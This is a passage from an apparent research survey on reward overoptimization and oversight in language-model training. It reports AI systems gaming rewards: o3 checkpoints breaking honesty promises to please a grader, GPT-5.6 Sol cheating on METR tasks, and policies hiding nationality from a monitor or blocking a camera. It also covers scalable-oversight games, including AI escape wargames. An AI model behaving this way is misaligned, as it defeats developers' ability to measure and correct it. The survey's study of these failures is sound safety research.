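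A single false credit can change whether GRPO reinforces or discourages a response. Suppose four responses score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the top score includes 0.2 for something the response did not do. That response's advantage is 0.6 − 0.525 = +0.075, so training reinforces it. Without the false credit, its advantage would be 0.4 − 0.475 = −0.075, and training would discourage it.

The MetaRubric method uses a judge to give each criterion three scores, which measure whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three counts. Between stages of training, the method puts more weight on the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often. It also rewrites unclear criteria, and keeps a change only if it brings the judge into closer agreement with a reference panel.

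The paper compares MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO and with GRPO variants that keep the rubric fixed. The table gives accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers.

| Policy | GRPO | Best GRPO variant | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

MetaRubric reports gains of 6 to 20 points over ordinary GRPO, but changing only the training algorithm achieved most of that improvement. The remaining lead is at most 1.8 points, and each setting was run only once. Removing the three-score check lowered results by 1.2 and 2.6 points on two other benchmarks, so the check probably helps.

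The finished rubric was of little use by itself. On the hard portion of HealthBench, a new Qwen3-4B policy trained on it scored 9.0, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Fan and Yoon suggest that the rubric helped because it changed along with the policy's mistakes. If so, a developer can't get a better rubric once and reuse it.

### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides a random subset of a prompt's criteria at each training step and scores all the responses to that prompt on the rest, always keeping at least three. It doesn't change the rubric or the judge. In the ibuprofen example, a response that only advises asking a doctor scores 8/15, or 0.53, on the full rubric. If the method hides the criterion for that stock advice, the advice earns nothing at that step and the response scores 5/12, or 0.42. Dropout adds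 no information about quality, so it belongs with conservative optimization even though it acts through the reward.

Before GRPO rescales the scores, dropout shrinks every response's average lead over its group by the same factor, but it adds more noise to a lead that comes from one criterion than to an equal lead spread over several. Suppose two responses each lead by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of four criteria. If the method hides each criterion half the time, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 1 point for the second. Noise should therefore slow broad improvement less than it slows the learning of tricks that satisfy only one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

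They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on benchmarks outside the training data and graded its responses with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the gold judge, and its input price was 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini. Without dropout, the results resembled those of the 2022 experiment with learned reward models. On the hard medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

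| 8-billion-parameter policy | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% hidden | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% hidden | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the peaks but made the decline smaller. The result is substantial in science but less certain in medicine. The paper's largest medical gain was 3 points, from a 4-billion-parameter policy that scored 26.2% with dropout and 23.2% without, but a second run with the same dropout setting scored 23.1%. Hiding about 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained to define a good answer.

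Many rubrics also state the same requirement several times. If three criteria are near-copies and the method hides each one half the time, all three are hidden together in only 12.5% of steps. A variant called Block Dropout hides similar criteria as a group, which raises the figure to 50%. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons.

Stopping training near the peak would still have worked better than either dropout setting in the table, though it requires occasional checks by a stronger judge. On science questions, the policy trained without dropout reached 67.5% near step 200, about 10 points higher than the policy trained with half the criteria hidden averaged late in training.

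### Whether the choice remains

Developers who use rubrics still face the choice between a better reward and a more conservative optimizer. Rubrics make the reward easier to improve, because a developer can see which criterion failed and whether the judge or the wording was at fault. But if a policy trains for long enough against a fixed rubric and a weak judge, its quality still rises and then falls, so the developer also needs to limit optimization.

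An ordinary KL penalty may not be the right way to limit optimization against a rubric reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares a standard rubric reward with a redesigned one, ProRubric, at four penalty strengths, averaging three runs for each. With the standard reward, penalties of up to β = 0.01 left appropriateness flat and reduced coverage. ProRubric led by 10.8 points without a penalty and by 20.1 at β = 0.01. Its lead shrank to 4.3 points at β = 0.04, which could mean a stronger penalty protects the standard reward or that it holds both policies back.

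Of the three remedies, RubricArmor has the best evidence for producing a better policy, since its advantage held across three policies and after correcting for length. Rubric Dropout has the best evidence for reducing overoptimization itself, because it tracked a gold score through the decline with and without dropout. However, it used only a weak judge, and dropout cannot supply a criterion missing from the rubric. MetaRubric's deletion test is more convincing than its training gains, and developers can run the test on any judge before training.

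## Whether either approach keeps pace with stronger policies

In most experiments so far, the policies had at most 8 billion parameters, and developers want to train far more capable ones. A policy can become more capable by gaining parameters, searching or training for longer, or learning to predict what its grader rewards. A reward model or KL limit that works under one of these changes may fail under another.

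### More parameters

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when the reward stays fixed and the policy grows. Their policies were small neural networks that controlled traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin doses and an Atari game in simulation. The team wrote nine proxy rewards with known flaws and varied the policies' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

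True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly as the policy passed some level of capability and switched behaviour. In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller policies learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which let highway traffic flow faster but left the car's passengers stuck. A developer who had tested only the smaller policies would have seen no reason to change the reward.

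Increasing policy size sometimes helped. When the Atari proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, larger policies flew better and also scored more points, which was the true goal.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether they could detect harmful policies by measuring the distance between each policy's actions and those of a smaller policy that people had approved. One detector scored a harmful policy above an acceptable one 89% of the time in one traffic task but only 45% of the time in the COVID task, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Each of the three detectors fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. Conservative optimization that limited the same distances would probably have blocked some good policies and allowed some harmful ones.

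The evidence from language models is mixed. Gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both policy sizes in the 2022 scaling experiment, but the largest policy in the creative-writing experiment declined earliest under reasoning judges. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between coding agents' scores on tests they can see and on held-out tests. The gap was smaller for more capable models, but even the strongest had one. In the simple grid worlds of *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models of up to 14 billion parameters still earned more observed reward without becoming safer.

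These findings are compatible. A more capable model can do more tasks properly, so it needs shortcuts less often, but training still rewards any shortcut that works. *SpecBench* also compares models that differ in much more than size, so its trend does not show the effect of adding parameters alone.

### More search

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) kept the policy and reward model fixed and varied only how hard a simulated robot searched. At each moment, the robot proposes 256 plans by adding noise to what its policy would do. A reward model trained on preference comparisons scores each plan, and the robot acts on a weighted average of the plans. The standard weights are proportional to exp(score/λ), so a lower λ means harder search. This is the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, with λ in place of β.

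The table gives true returns, where higher is better. Gentle search uses λ = 3 and hard search λ = 0.01.

| Task and labels | No search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |
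| Running, 2,000 crowd-sourced labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |

The last column shows that hard search helps when the reward is right. When the reward was learned, the robot did worse with hard search than with no search in all four rows. On another task, opening a window, search helped at every number of labels.

The reward model trained on human labels had the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons (97%) but the worst result. The labeler had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did so with only the clear pairs. A planner chooses among similar plans, so it depends on the comparisons that people find hardest.

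Errors in a fixed reward model also matter more as the number of samples grows. If its errors on the proposed plans have a standard deviation of σ, picking the best-scoring of N plans can lose up to σ√(N − 1) to those errors. Going from 16 plans to 256 raises this limit from 3.9σ to 16σ, while the best score, if scores are normally distributed, rises only from about 1.8 to 2.8 standard deviations above the average. The limit is a worst case, but it means that a reward model accurate enough for choosing among a few plans may guarantee nothing when choosing among many.

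The paper proposes a test for when to search less.

1. An evaluator ranks 100 pairs of plans that the planner itself has proposed.
2. The share c of pairs that the reward model orders the same way gives an estimated correlation, ρ = sin(π(c − ½)).
3. If ρ is zero or less, the robot does not search and weights all the plans equally.
4. Otherwise, the robot ignores plans that score below a cutoff and weights the rest by how far they exceed it. The cutoff rises with ρ.

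If the scores are normally distributed, the robot ignores only the lowest-scoring 6% of plans at 60% agreement, the lower half at 80%, and all but the top fifth at 90%.

When Bakshi and Bose ranked the 100 pairs by true return, the robot succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86–94% of the return it got without search. So the test prevented most of the loss on these tasks, but search still did not improve the return. The test was also too cautious on the window task. The drawer opened in 10 of 10 runs when a second person ranked the pairs, but in only 5 of 10 when the person whose labels had trained the reward model ranked them. The test therefore needs an evaluator who does not share the reward model's mistakes.

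The experiment used simulated robots and small networks, with ten runs for most settings. Still, it isolates the effect of search more cleanly than the language-model studies do, because nothing else about the policy changed.

### Policies that model their grader

A policy can also learn what its grader rewards and act on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking* and measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the developer's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. If the first copy favors finishing the task over honesty more than the second does, the model is following the grader.

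Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to checkpoints from OpenAI's o3 training run, taken before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
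| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was less honest than the early one under a bad grader and more honest under a good one. A correct reward therefore shapes the later policy more effectively, but an error in the reward does more damage. Good behaviour may also stop where the policy expects no grader. Training scores would not distinguish a policy that follows a correct grader from one that wants what the developer wants.

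A KL penalty offers limited help if the reference policy already optimizes for its grader. Resetting the reference during training carries the same risk. An earlier reference might avoid this, but the policy would lose whatever it learned in between.

The evidence comes from one training run and relies on beliefs that the researchers implanted, and the trend varied across coding tasks. But deliberately training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit its tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. This links reward hacking in training to following the grader's preferences elsewhere.

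An evaluation of a released model shows how much exploitation can distort a score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

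| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

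A developer who ran the same checks without looking for cheating would have got a figure about 24 times as high as the lowest one. In training, those checks would have reinforced the cheating, as happened with the unmonitored coding agent described earlier. The evaluation does not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was modelling its grader or repeating habits from training, but either would defeat a fixed check.

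### Whether graders can improve with policies

Developers might be able to strengthen the reward model along with the policy. In the 2022 formula, retraining the reward model during a run raises gold reward, but this assumes that people can still judge the policy's work. If they can't, weaker AI systems may have to supervise stronger ones, an approach called *scalable oversight*.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model this as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a stronger opponent they call Houdini. Each has an Elo rating for the game, and the Guard wins with probability

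P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the two ratings. A model's rating in a role depends on its general ability, which they measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. Below some minimum ability the game rating is flat. It then rises in a straight line until further ability no longer helps. Graders keep pace only if the Guard's line rises at least as steeply as Houdini's.

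"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested language models in four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general Elo rating was 400 points above that of the initial overseer, called the Guard.

| Game | Guard's role | As models improve | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
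| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | Guards improve faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Audit a program for a hidden flaw | Opponents improve faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated escape | Guards improve, opponents hardly change | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The rates for the other three games are about one in ten, even though Guards gained more from general ability in two of them.

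These estimates already allow for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Suppose that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, and that both gain one game point for each point of general ability. Against a Houdini 400 points more able, the Guard loses that advantage and wins 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two 200-point steps, each Guard keeps a 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. If Houdini instead has a 100-point advantage at equal ability, a single 400-point step succeeds 5% of the time, and two 200-point steps both succeed 2% of the time. Nesting therefore helps when supervision is easier than evasion but lowers the chance of success when it is harder.

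Reward modelling is easier than the games in one respect, because training averages over many responses and a reward model does not have to catch a determined opponent every time. But Engels and colleagues only prompted models to act as opponents, whereas reinforcement learning gives a policy thousands of updates against the same grader, which makes the grader's task harder. They also treated successive steps as independent, although an error that one Guard misses could carry over to the next.

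More capable models may not automatically be better graders. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no link between general capability and monitoring performance across nine models, but a sample that small could reveal only a large effect.

### Restraint that needs less from the grader

The other hope is to restrain training in a way that works even when the grader cannot recognise bad behaviour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this for tasks with several steps. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it, while MONA credits it only with

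immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this judgement on what happened afterwards.

Suppose a model first writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. Simple tests and thorough tests both earn a reward of 0.9 for being correct. The code then earns 1.0 with simple tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.9 for simple tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so it favours simple tests. MONA gives both 0.9, so it favours neither. If the overseer adds 0.1 for good coverage, MONA favours thorough tests.

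Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the same rewards for both methods and ten random seeds for each. Models trained with MONA earned less reward than those trained the ordinary way, but their code did better on held-out tests.

In a second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without giving the applicant's nationality, then make a decision from the summary. The team built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. The policy from ordinary training scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, and its decisions changed when the team changed only that detail. The policy trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and the same change had little effect on its decisions.

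The monitor that penalised mentions of nationality probably did little to cause the concealment. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded such mentions, and ordinary training still produced summaries that conveyed nationality without stating it. MONA worked because it stopped rewarding the first step for the results of the second.

The third experiment was a grid world in which an agent could earn extra reward by blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the released data and found that ordinary training exploited the reward in 91.5% of cases and MONA in none. MONA did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Those results used exact approval computed from a desired policy. When Heath replaced it with a learned approval model, the best run showed no exploitation but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training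 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure may reflect too little training.

MONA's main drawback is that it gives up good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which baffled expert players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would not have approved it. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and correcting the reward is enough.

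Under MONA, the overseer doesn't have to recognise a harmful plan that spans several steps, but must still judge each step. A more capable policy can do more harm in one step, so developers may have to shorten the steps. MONA also doesn't prevent flattery or padding in a single response, because the whole response is one step. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results of letting a frozen model finish the task, the policy learned to exploit that model and multi-step reward hacking returned.

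MONA also does not stop a policy from carrying out a plan it learned elsewhere, since it removes only the incentive that this training would otherwise create. A policy that already follows its grader could still look for ways to win approval.

### Varying the grader and the restraint together

The robot experiment is a small example of how the two approaches combine. With 500 labels for the drawer task, hard search had a true return of 504. Collecting half of those labels on the planner's own behaviour raised it to 834. Keeping the original labels but penalising disagreement among five reward models raised it to 801. Doing both raised it to 975, which was better than not searching at all. The combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains, so the two approaches partly overlapped, but adding either one to the other still helped.

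*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines the two approaches at deployment. It adapts methods for cautious agents to language models and uses statistical calibration to give formal guarantees over a sequence of actions. This could limit the harm from a policy that has learned to exploit its reward, but it doesn't show how to keep a policy from learning to do so during training.

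No public study varies grader strength and the limits on optimization together while training frontier models. The creative-writing experiment varied both judge size and β, but in separate runs and with judges of at most 14 billion parameters. So nobody outside the large developers can say whether a stronger grader allows a frontier policy to be optimized further before overoptimization sets in, or whether the policy's own improvement cancels that benefit.

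Better behaviour in released models would not show whether either approach keeps pace with stronger policies. METR warns that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection, and that a standard pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
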